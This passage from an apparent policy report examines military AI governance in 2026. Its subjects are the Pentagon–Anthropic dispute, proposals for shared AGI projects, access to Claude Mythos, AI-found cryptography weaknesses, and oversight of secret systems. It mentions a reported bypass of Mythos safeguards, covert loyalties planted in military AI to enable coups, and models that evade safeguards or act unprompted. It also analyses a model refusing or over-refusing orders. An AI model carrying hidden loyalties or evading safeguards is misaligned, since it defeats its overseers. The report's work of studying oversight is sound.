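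| OpenAI's principles, July | Allowed within limits that people set | No "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring | Depends on the deployment; OpenAI may see little of secret work |

OpenAI brought in David Kris, a national security expert, to help run the process of drawing up the principles and give his independent judgment. It also held listening sessions across the company and involved staff from research, safety, policy and government partnerships. OpenAI does not mention any survey, request for comments or session for outsiders, though a year earlier it had surveyed the public on how ChatGPT, its civilian chatbot, should answer contentious questions. OpenAI wants the principles to develop through cases, as common law does. Unlike courts, which usually publish their decisions, it promises only to share its precedents within the company, as far as secrecy allows, and to announce any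 resulting changes to the principles.

### An elected government or a vendor's terms

One argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a president and, through Congress, cut off money for a war, but have no such power over Amodei or Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A company allowed to forbid one lawful use could later forbid others, perhaps after a change of owner or a staff revolt. If every supplier did this, commanders would have to learn different company rules for each model. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, supported the department in court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) complained that Lin had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that such a supplier creates.

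Anthropic's own warnings add to this case. The Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) noted that the company had long described advanced AI as dangerous enough to need the kind of controls governments place on weapons. If Anthropic is right, it is understandable that officials would not want a private firm to set the terms.

On the other side, "lawful" is a weak limit where the law predates what AI can do. The Defense Intelligence Agency, one of the Pentagon's spy agencies, bought records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and the department's lawyers approved. When analysts had to read such records by hand, the number of analysts limited how many people they could follow. A model can read all of the records and write a profile of everyone in a city. The rules that would allow this were written when it was impossible, and no legislature chose that outcome.

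The department itself also sets much of what counts as lawful here. Its directive on autonomous weapons is policy that the secretary can rewrite. An "any lawful use" clause therefore binds the military partly to rules that it makes and can waive. Hegseth's appeal to the American people is weaker than it sounds, because their representatives have passed so few laws on the subject.

The Pentagon has the stronger argument about who should make the final decision, but that does not mean it should decide alone. A statute on both uses would address Anthropic's complaint without giving any company a veto, and OpenAI says it supports such legislation. Until it exists, a supplier's refusal is a crude substitute. Refusal can delay a use and draw attention to it, but the department can go to a competitor, as it did within hours.

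The argument that elected governments should control military decisions also doesn't justify how the government treated Anthropic. Officials would have kept that control just as well by declining to buy Claude. Trying to stop every defence contractor from doing any business with the company added nothing to democratic control, and it gave other suppliers a reason not to voice their doubts.

### What remained of Responsible AI

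If suppliers may not set limits, the department has to apply its own. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined how prepared it was to do so. A Senate committee requested the review in 2024, and GAO published its findings on October 14. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the department reported 378 uses of AI as of February. A 2022 plan divided Responsible AI into 64 lines of work and spread them among the department's many branches, with guidance from the central AI office.

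That central office was short of staff. The Responsible AI team had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Three people could not look closely at 378 systems, even if the branches did most of the work. The office had also lost standing. Its head reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, but since then the office has come under the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael, who holds that post, negotiated with Anthropic and also runs the Barrier Removal Board.

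GAO recommended that the AI office address its staffing needs and define who does what, and how often, in the forum where officials discuss Responsible AI. It also suggested that Congress consider requiring the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI. The 2020 principles remain in the department's guidance, and GAO still describes Responsible AI as the means of applying them. But GAO also noted that the term gained a new meaning in January, which includes using models without a supplier's limits on lawful use. Officials can therefore cite Responsible AI to justify either adding or removing safeguards.

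### Where the public came in

Nobody in this dispute asked the public what a military model should refuse to do. Hegseth wrote the strategy for his department, and Anthropic chose its two bans itself. In March the department planned a working group on AI, privacy and national security, but OpenAI listed only AI companies, cloud providers and department staff as members.

Fifteen briefs from outside groups supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and one supported the Pentagon. Those on Anthropic's side included 149 former judges, retired military officers, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The filers had lawyers and chose to take part, so the count is weak evidence of what Americans think. The court turned away a one-page brief from an individual. The judges had to decide whether the Pentagon had broken the law, not whether its rules for AI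 were good.

Publicity achieved more. OpenAI tightened its contract within three days of announcing it, after critics who had seen only extracts found fault with the wording. The lawsuits made public the emails and the description of Claude Gov, which neither side had been eager to publish. In both cases, the disclosure of some of the terms allowed people to object, but only to those terms.

Foreigners had even less say. The suppliers' limits on surveillance protect Americans or people inside the country conducting it. Anthropic's policy expressly allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, and OpenAI accepts that states will collect it. None of these bans protects someone living abroad whose messages an American model analyzes, and no court or company in the dispute had reason to ask what that person would want.

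## 2025 to December 2026: sharing powerful AI with other countries

Foreigners had no say in the Pentagon's dispute with its suppliers, but proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give other countries a share in the most powerful AI. Some would also give them a vote on how it behaves. In practice, foreign organisations got supervised use of an American company's models, and in June 2026 the American government cut off their access to the newest models for about two weeks.

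### A project owned by several governments

The most detailed design is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. It is a work-in-progress note with a draft treaty attached, and its writer expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The design is modelled on Intelsat, which governments set up under interim terms in 1964 to run communications satellites.

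The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. Taiwan would not be a founder, because excluding it would make China more likely to join later. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies could otherwise manage. Members would promise not to use more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations to train a model unless the project approved and could check that the model would not automate AI research.

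The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Later investors, including companies, could buy another 23 percent. All countries "in good standing", meaning those that respect the training limit and do not attack members, would share the last 10 percent for free. Half of it would be split equally and half by population.

A country outside the project but in good standing would also get cheap, restricted use of the models, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that broke the training limit would lose all of this. The share of profit might be modest. If the project made $1 trillion a year in profit and 190 countries qualified, a country with 1 percent of their population, or about 80 million people, would receive 0.076 percent of the profit. That is about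 $760 million, or less than $10 a person. Americans, who would have paid for their share, would receive roughly $1,500 a person.

Votes are proportional to equity, and ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make those alone. Major decisions include setting the basic content of the model's behaviour specification, deploying a model, and releasing its weights. Forethought gives two rules for major decisions. Its main proposal requires two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine), while its draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes.

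That difference could decide whether anyone outside Washington has a real say over alignment. Companies may own shares but can't vote them. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percent, or 67.5 percent of the vote. It could then rewrite the specification by itself under the draft treaty, but under the main proposal it would still have to persuade five other founders.

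Countries outside the project would have almost no say, because only those that contribute more than 1 percent of the investment would sit on its board. The draft does suggest that the specification should stop the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. Outsiders would benefit from that rule but depend on the members to follow it.

Reagan could not bind his successors to share missile defences, and Forethought tries to solve the same problem with engineering. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding state could shut any of them down. If the technology allows, each founding state would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of them would have to agree to decrypt the model. These measures would make it harder for an American president to seize the finished system, but they would not force a president to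 let anyone else use it.

By working with partners, the United States would gain money, scientists and a secure supply of chips. Its partners could also threaten it. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips and could refuse to sell them to America, or sell them to China. Allies could close their markets to American AI, forbid their citizens to work on it or build a rival system together. Forethought concedes that such threats look unlikely now and would become plausible only if governments believed that AGI was close and that missing out could leave them powerless. It also thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as something like electricity or the internet, and then the main attraction would be sharing the cost.

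### Why the votes might matter so much

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a companion note from Forethought, argues that the first AGI project could end up governing the world. Any such project has to choose a specification, and the obvious choice is to give its own board the final say wherever the specification is unclear or needs to change. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the board would control a system that might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other states and stop anyone from building an equally powerful system. No one could force the board to hand power back, though it could choose to.

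This depends on progress being fast, sustained and concentrated in one project, and Forethought says only that the evidence cannot rule out such progress. A company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its own government could take it over first. A single government has no higher authority to stop it. That is the main reason to prefer a coalition, where the other members can resist if one turns authoritarian.

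If the argument is right, the specification would be something like a constitution for people who never agreed to it, which would give them a strong claim to be heard. Forethought still prefers a coalition of democracies to a global vote. It doubts that the United States would accept a global vote, and cites a survey in which 64 percent of people across 24 countries considered rule by a strong leader or the military a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the coalition. It also estimates that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more.

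More than seven billion people live outside the nine founding countries, and counting in powers of ten makes leaving them out seem like a small loss. The point about American consent is much stronger, but it only explains why outsiders would not get votes. It is not a reason to avoid asking for their views, which the project could do without the United States giving up any control.

Outsiders would get benefits and reassurances instead, partly to discourage them from sabotaging the project.

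### Selling shares to the world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave AI development to companies and let people everywhere buy shares in them. In the version he describes most fully, one American company leads, and foreign governments, including rivals, could own its shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country.

All shares earn the same profit, but they come in classes with different voting power. In his illustration, a Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share a thousand. Anyone might be able to buy Class A shares. Classes B and C could be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, and Class C shares could initially go to a few key parties.

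The classes can separate profit from control almost completely. If a company had a million Class A shares, 100,000 Class B shares and 10,000 Class C shares, the Class A owners would hold 90 percent of the company and receive 90 percent of its dividends, but have only 8 percent of the votes. The Class C owners would hold less than 1 percent of the company and have 83 percent of the votes. A foreign government with Class A shares could vote on how the company trains its models but would usually be outvoted.

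Bostrom defends the scheme mainly by comparing it with the likely alternatives. A project owned by the American government would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who are not American. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, he puts such a project at 0.96 and world share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The comparison makes his scheme look somewhat better than it should, because it measures share ownership, and votes would be much more concentrated if there were powerful Class C shares. A poor country could still gain something, for instance if a charity bought shares for its people.

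The American government would have to change little, which is the scheme's main political advantage. It could still regulate the company, block products, vet staff and restrict exports. It would give up the option of nationalising the company, taxing it punitively or forcing foreigners to sell their stakes. In return, rivals that had invested in the company would have less reason to sabotage it or race against it, and rich people at home would lobby to protect it.

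Military use is the weak point of sharing AI through foreign investment. Bostrom expects that the host government would want full access to the best models and might forbid their sale abroad. He compares the company with today's American defence contractors, whose foreign investors may have to accept limits on their voting rights and access to information. A foreign shareholder might therefore receive dividends from a classified version of a model without learning anything about it.

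### Who could use Claude Mythos

Anthropic built Claude Mythos as a commercial model, but it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that governments treated it almost as a weapon. Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the NSA use it in operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The decisions about who else could have Mythos are the closest public evidence of how the United States would share a military system, though Anthropic made many of those decisions itself.

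| Date in 2026 | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | Anthropic starts Project Glasswing, which lends Mythos Preview to defenders | About 50 organisations search their own software for flaws |
| June 2 | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries | About 200 have been offered access, if they meet its security requirements |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars all foreign nationals from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic switches both off for every customer |
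| June 26 | Commerce lets Anthropic supply some "trusted partners" | Selected organisations regain Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls but keeps the power to restore them | Glasswing resumes its expansion, and Fable 5 returns to the public |
| September 1 | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 | Only approved Glasswing partners may use it |

In the spring the White House had opposed Anthropic's wish to widen access, according to ITdaily's *White House and Anthropic disagree (again) over access to Mythos*. The June expansion followed several weeks of work with the government. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose organisations whose failure would be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic would not name them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model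 Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), but Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* listed 14 of the countries, citing the Financial Times: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, India, Japan, South Korea and eight in western Europe.

The United States had its own reason to approve of this. American companies and agencies run much of the same software as everyone else, so when a Belgian or Korean partner repairs a flaw, the repair often protects Americans too. The government had once adopted a public cipher for the same reason.

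The order of June 12 reversed the policy. The Commerce Department required a licence for anyone outside the United States and any foreigner inside it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described it as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials said that another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Mythos, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company understood the complaint to concern Fable 5, its general-release model. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique had found a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

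One official told Axios, more revealingly, that the models had to stay locked until American national security agencies had hardened their own systems. Allied governments had systems to harden too, and some were already using Mythos to do it. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, because the same administration had been loosening controls on selling advanced chips to China. DW reported that officials also worried about military intelligence users in China and Russia, but that concern is not a reason to exclude Britain.

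Britain asked for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* quoted a source who gave the request "zero chance" and reported that any relief would probably apply to every country at once. The European Union had been offered access in early June after weeks of negotiation, but lost it within days. At the G7 summit in Evian, allied delegations discussed access for "trusted partners" with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models* reported that these partners could be countries or companies. Lutnick's department allowed the first partners back on June 26, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported that Anthropic had resolved the administration's security concerns by then.

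The allies regained access but gained no right to it. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, said in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) that partners should help set the controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". The EU kept negotiating for access to Mythos and used a cyber model from OpenAI in the meantime.

Foreign officials came closest to influencing the models' behaviour through testing. Before the launch of Fable 5, the British AI Security Institute, along with the American government and private testers, spent weeks trying to break its safeguards. A tester who finds a weakness can get it fixed, but does not decide what the model should refuse. Even this role shrank when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute, though it gave the model to comparable American bodies, according to a Financial Times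 report described in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted that British officials feared a "protectionist" trend. The EU's cybersecurity agency received the older Mythos 5.

Later that month Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the institute would not get the next models from either company. On December 1 the institute published tests of two of OpenAI's strongest models with their safeguards off, so the loss of access was not permanent. But neither the institute nor its government could make the companies give it access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside testers will need more access as models improve, which would make depending on the companies' permission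 a bigger problem.

### The cryptography announcement

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI disclosing that researchers at both companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had been testing unreleased models "in recent months".

The companies told the American government first and agreed with it on what to disclose and when. Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that the centre had heard from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The public heard on December 2, when three American agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that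 the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that eight large technology companies backed the call that day. The two discoverers gave their own account three days later.

None of them named the affected algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld their methods and the dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how long the government knew before it warned anyone.

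There is a fair case for not naming the weak algorithm. Naming it would have shown attackers where to look, and defenders can act without knowing which one it is. The remedy for all of them is to switch to the post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and are not affected by the weaknesses. A rival laboratory could still infer from the warning that there is something to find, but the companies pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

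The case is weaker for messages people have already sent. Anyone who recorded them may be able to decrypt them later, and new standards will not protect them. A foreign ministry can't tell whether its old cables are exposed unless it knows which algorithm is weak. The government that received the findings includes the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications.

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, and to have NIST, the civilian standards agency, speak for the government instead of the NSA. He also thinks the existing process for deciding whether to reveal software flaws is biased. In an update on December 7, he cited a Reuters report that the NSA had already halted AI research on cryptography at the companies and had proposed rules for future work. He considers this unwise and unlikely to succeed.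 It would also give one agency some control over what American companies discover, as well as what they announce.

### What China releases and what it keeps

Chinese companies have shared far more than American ones. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and others followed. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model in early December 2026 was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that it was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public.

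Someone who downloads a model's weights has no say over the original model but fully controls their own copy. Neither an American export order nor the Chinese government can switch that copy off. After the events of June, a government that wanted AI it could not lose would have had good reason to prefer a slightly weaker Chinese model.

These are civilian products, however, released largely to win users and developers, so they are weak evidence of what the People's Liberation Army has. Some of the public evidence about the army's AI comes from research papers, purchase notices and arms fairs. In 2024 researchers linked to the army described ChatBIT, an intelligence tool they had built on an early version of Llama, the open model from the American company Meta. In 2025 the state arms manufacturer Norinco showed a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's technology. The army, like the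 Pentagon, seems to adapt commercial models, but China has had no equivalent of the court cases that brought Claude Gov's safeguards into public view. Outsiders can't safely infer from the three-month lag in public models how far behind or ahead a classified Chinese system might be.

ChatBIT also shows that a licence may not prevent military use of an openly released model. Meta's licence prohibited such use, but Meta could not stop the researchers once they had the weights.

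China's diplomatic proposals are generous about civilian AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai, partly as a way to stop a few countries and companies from keeping AI to themselves. A 2021 Chinese position paper on military AI urged major powers to show restraint and not to seek absolute military advantage. Neither proposal offers to show foreigners a military system or let them comment on its rules, and the United States has not offered to do so either.

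### Talks about military AI

The United States and China have agreed most easily on a one-sentence statement, affirmed by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024, that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement didn't require either government to disclose anything, and they can't check each other's compliance.

Their successors' talks covered more subjects but produced less in writing. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. After Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but did not describe them. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written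 statement from the talks. The incident channel may be more useful than the guardrails, since a government can report that a system failed without revealing how it works.

The main series of conferences on military AI is REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023.

| Process | What participants endorsed | Who joined | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
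| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | A general call for responsible military use | About 60 countries, including the United States and China | Israel attended but did not sign; the hosts did not invite Russia |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | A fuller blueprint, including human control over nuclear decisions | About 60 countries, including the United States | China |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Human responsibility for weapons, testing, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows | 35 of the 85 countries present, including Britain, France and Germany | The United States and China |
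| Paris Call, November 2026 | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious AI incidents | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic | The United States, China, Google and Meta |

None of these texts is binding. REAIM's commitments became more specific over three conferences, but first China and then the United States stopped endorsing them. As a result, the countries with the most to disclose had made the fewest commitments by 2026. At A Coruña the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the problem a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government fears restricting itself while its adversaries do not.

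The Paris Call and the proposed "Manchester Compact" both cover AI safety and security in general rather than military systems specifically. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed the compact on November 30 and wants to pursue it when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents, but it had no signatories when he proposed it. If the final text required armed forces to disclose incidents, it would go beyond anything the major powers have accepted, and that clause would probably be the hardest to negotiate.

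The United Nations has come closest to asking outsiders about military AI. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 159 to 2, with Russia and North Korea against, to affirm that international law applies to military AI. It also asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views on the subject and invited companies, scientists and campaign groups to contribute. Like the Pentagon's 2019 consultation, this gathered opinions about military AI in general, and no government had to respond to them or apply them to its own systems. In November 2026 the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework on AI risks within a year.

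### Exemptions for armed forces

Governments that have written binding rules for AI have mostly exempted their own armed forces. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a company runs them. If a defence ministry adapts a model to analyse targets, the Act does not cover that system unless someone later uses it for another purpose, such as policing. A company that sells the same product to armies and hospitals also has to comply.

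The exemption applies to AI systems, and the Act has separate duties for the general-purpose models that companies build them on. European officials can therefore examine the commercial version of a model sold in Europe, but the Act gives them no power over a version made only for an army. An outsider may want to know precisely how the two versions differ, as the commercial and military versions of Claude show. One reason for the exemption is that the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, any of which could regulate its own forces.

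The Council of Europe, a human rights body that is separate from the EU and has many members outside it, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention excludes national defence. Governments also need not apply it to national security work, although that work must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention therefore adds little to the human rights obligations that already bind an intelligence agency using AI to watch citizens.

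The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a similar gap, because its mandate covers only the non-military domain. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on what AI can do and what harm it may cause, but their reports may not tell governments what policy to adopt. The panel can study how often commercial models deceive their users or fail under attack, and its findings would be relevant to military models built from commercial ones, but it has no right to ask an army whether its own version does the same.

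### The designs set against 2026

Governments and companies made no arrangement like the international project, and the only one like Bostrom's scheme was the freedom to buy shares in some AI companies.

| Arrangement | What outsiders receive | Who receives it | Their say over the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's project | Use, some profits and a promise not to attack | Countries that give up rival training | Votes for members, with the United States far ahead; almost none for others |
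| Bostrom's companies | Dividends | Anyone who can afford shares | Votes, mostly held by owners of special shares |
| Claude Mythos | Supervised use | About 200 organisations and a few public agencies | None by right; some test the safeguards |
| AI-found weaknesses in cryptography | A warning for the public, more for close allies | Everyone, in stages | None |
| Chinese open models | The weights | Anyone who downloads them | None over the original, complete control of a copy |

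Under Bostrom's scheme, the June order would still have cost foreign shareholders their access to the model, even though they kept their shares, because he leaves export controls with the host government. Their votes could not have helped, because a company's owners can't vote to break the law. Forethought's design requires a two-thirds majority for deployment, so the United States could block a release on its own. The other founders could have retaliated by shutting down the data centres, but that would have cut off everyone, including themselves.

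The allies also did not use the threats that Forethought's plan partly relies on. Britain lobbied, and the G7 countries negotiated over dinner. No ally is publicly known to have threatened to hold back chip-making machines. In late June, while the restrictions were still in place, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement to secure AI supply chains. But the allies stood to lose a useful tool for a few weeks, not their independence, so their mild response is weak evidence of what they would do if they thought superintelligence was a year away.

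Europe did refuse to bargain over its laws. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Axios that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale in Europe. This gives it some influence over how American models behave, even without Washington's invitation, but only over the versions that companies want to sell in Europe.

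## Institutions that could bring outside input into a secret system

No arrangement in 2026 gave outsiders a right to influence how a military AI system behaves. Many of the institutions that could give them that influence already exist, and several have long experience of secret programmes. These institutions are easier to assess against a particular decision. Suppose a defence ministry is adapting a commercial model to help plan air strikes, and must decide whether the model should refuse an order it judges unlawful.

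Under American military law, soldiers may presume that an order is lawful, and they disobey at their own risk, but the presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. The ministry could train the model to follow the same rule, or decide that it should be more or less cautious than a soldier.

### A duty to report

Outsiders can't comment on a system they don't know exists, so a law has to require officials to tell someone about it. The Pentagon must already report its special access programmes to Congress's defence committees every year, and must normally give 30 days' notice before starting a new one. For the most sensitive programmes, the secretary can restrict this information to the chair and ranking minority member of each committee. A handful of legislators should therefore learn that a secret Pentagon AI project exists, but they may learn little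 more than its purpose and cost.

Congress has set more specific duties for autonomous weapons in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Since the 2024 act, the department has had to brief the committees within 30 days of changing its directive on such weapons. The 2026 act also requires written notice whenever officials waive the directive's review process, stating the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. Officials do not have to send another notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected. A model that only recommends targets to people might not count as a weapon under these rules.

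The 2026 act also requires the department to assess its "major" AI systems by January 2028, including their compliance with ethical principles. A major system is one with at least 500 users a year, and systems still in research don't count. A strike-planning model with forty users would therefore not have to be assessed. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems could have very few users.

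In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would impose reporting duties on companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The companies would have to tell the department who can access their model weights and whether their models have evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would also have to report the theft of weights within 72 hours and serious flaws or worrying behaviour within seven days, and confirm every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

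The bill would mainly help the Pentagon learn about its suppliers and would reveal less about the Pentagon itself. It also depends on suppliers being able to see what their models do. A company in Anthropic's position cannot read the prompts on a classified network, so it would have nothing to report if the strike-planning model obeyed an order it should have refused.

### What the rule could say

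Cullen O'Keefe and three other legal scholars made the fullest case for "law-following AI" in a 2025 article in the *Fordham Law Review*. They want developers to build AI agents that refuse to break a broad set of laws, whoever gives the order. They worry most about AI agents that work for governments. A leader who wants to commit a crime has always needed many people to help, and some of them refuse or talk. With perfectly obedient AI agents, a leader would no longer need those people.

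Whose reading of the law the model should follow is a harder question. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers secretly advised that the CIA's brutal interrogation methods were legal, and the department withdrew its main opinion two years later. A model that accepted the government's official legal advice would have treated those methods as legal. But if the model relied on its own reading, whoever trained it would have great influence, and the Pentagon says it fears Anthropic having that kind of influence.

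Accuracy is also a problem, because unlawful orders are presumably rare. Suppose 10 orders in 10,000 are unlawful, and the model objects to nine of them but also to 1 percent of the lawful ones, which is about 100 orders. Only nine of its roughly 109 objections would be right. If the model refused every order it objected to, it would block about eleven lawful orders for each unlawful one it stopped.

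The ministry could instead have the model refuse only plainly unlawful orders and send doubtful ones to a military lawyer. Lawful orders that the model doubts would then be delayed instead of blocked, though a delayed strike can also lead to deaths. The lawyer might start approving everything after seeing that more than nine in ten warnings are false. This also requires lawyers who feel free to say no, and Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the army and the air force in February 2025.

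A separate proposal would ban hidden loyalties. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned that a head of state or a company executive could have military AI trained to serve them secretly, and use it to seize power. A government could easily publish a ban, since it would tell an enemy nothing useful. The Pentagon also has a reason to want one, since a supplier could plant a hidden loyalty too. But every military model must obey somebody, so the ban means little unless the specification also states who that is and what happens if that person breaks the law.

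### A public text and a secret annex

For the strike-planning model, the ministry could publish something like this: "The model refuses plainly unlawful orders. When it has serious doubts, it stops, gives its reasons and refers the order to a legal officer. It keeps a record of both." A classified annex would contain the details an enemy could exploit, such as how long the model waits for the legal officer and what it does when someone jams its communications.

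The American rules for drone strikes show how such an arrangement can go wrong. In 2013 the Obama administration published a summary of its policy for strikes outside war zones, which required near certainty that no civilian would die. It released the full document only in 2016, after a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union. President Trump replaced the policy in 2017 but did not publish the new one. Until the government released it in 2021, after more lawsuits, the only official text the public could read was the old policy.

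A ministry could reduce this risk by promising that the annex will never contradict the public text, and by letting a legislative committee read both. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the annex, a short string of characters computed from its text and some random data. The string reveals nothing about the contents, but changing one word would produce a different string. An inspector could therefore check after an accident that nobody had rewritten the annex.

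The United States will soon have a small test of the split format. The 2026 defence act created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to write policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist today, including AGI. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee's report is due by January 31, 2027, and must cover "ethical, policy, and technical guardrails" for human decisions. The report may have a classified annex, but the defence department must publish the rest.

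The committee was not designed to hear from outsiders. Nearly all its seats belong to Pentagon officials, although the secretary may add people from defence innovation centres, and nothing in the section requires it to consult the public. Basumallik and colleagues note that it has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before the report is due. By June 30, three months after the deadline for setting it up, they had found no public sign that the department had done so. The committee will cease to exist at the end of 2027.

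The act also does not require the Pentagon to list forbidden uses of AI. The Biden administration issued such a list for national security in 2024, and WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that nobody had rescinded it a year later.

### Legislators and inspectors general

Legislative committees can demand documents, question officials in closed session and cut off money, but they may struggle to understand what they hear. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few legislators who knew about a secret programme of warrantless wiretaps, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". The rules barred him from consulting his staff, so he could not properly evaluate the programme. Similarly, a senator told that a model wrongly objects to 1 percent of lawful orders would need an expert to point out that, if unlawful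 orders are much rarer than that, most of the model's objections are wrong.

A committee with staff and time can do much better. Senate investigators went through more than six million pages of CIA records on the interrogation programme, and in 2014 they published a long summary that contradicted what the agency had told its overseers. During the investigation, CIA officers searched the investigators' computers. But by the time the summary came out, the programme was over and twelve years had passed since it began, long enough for developers to have replaced an AI model many times.

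Inspectors general work inside the agencies they examine. They can read records, issue subpoenas and take complaints from staff. The Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and the public gets an unclassified version within 60 days (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). For the strike-planning model, the inspector could read the log of every order the model questioned and see how often and how quickly the lawyer overruled the model.

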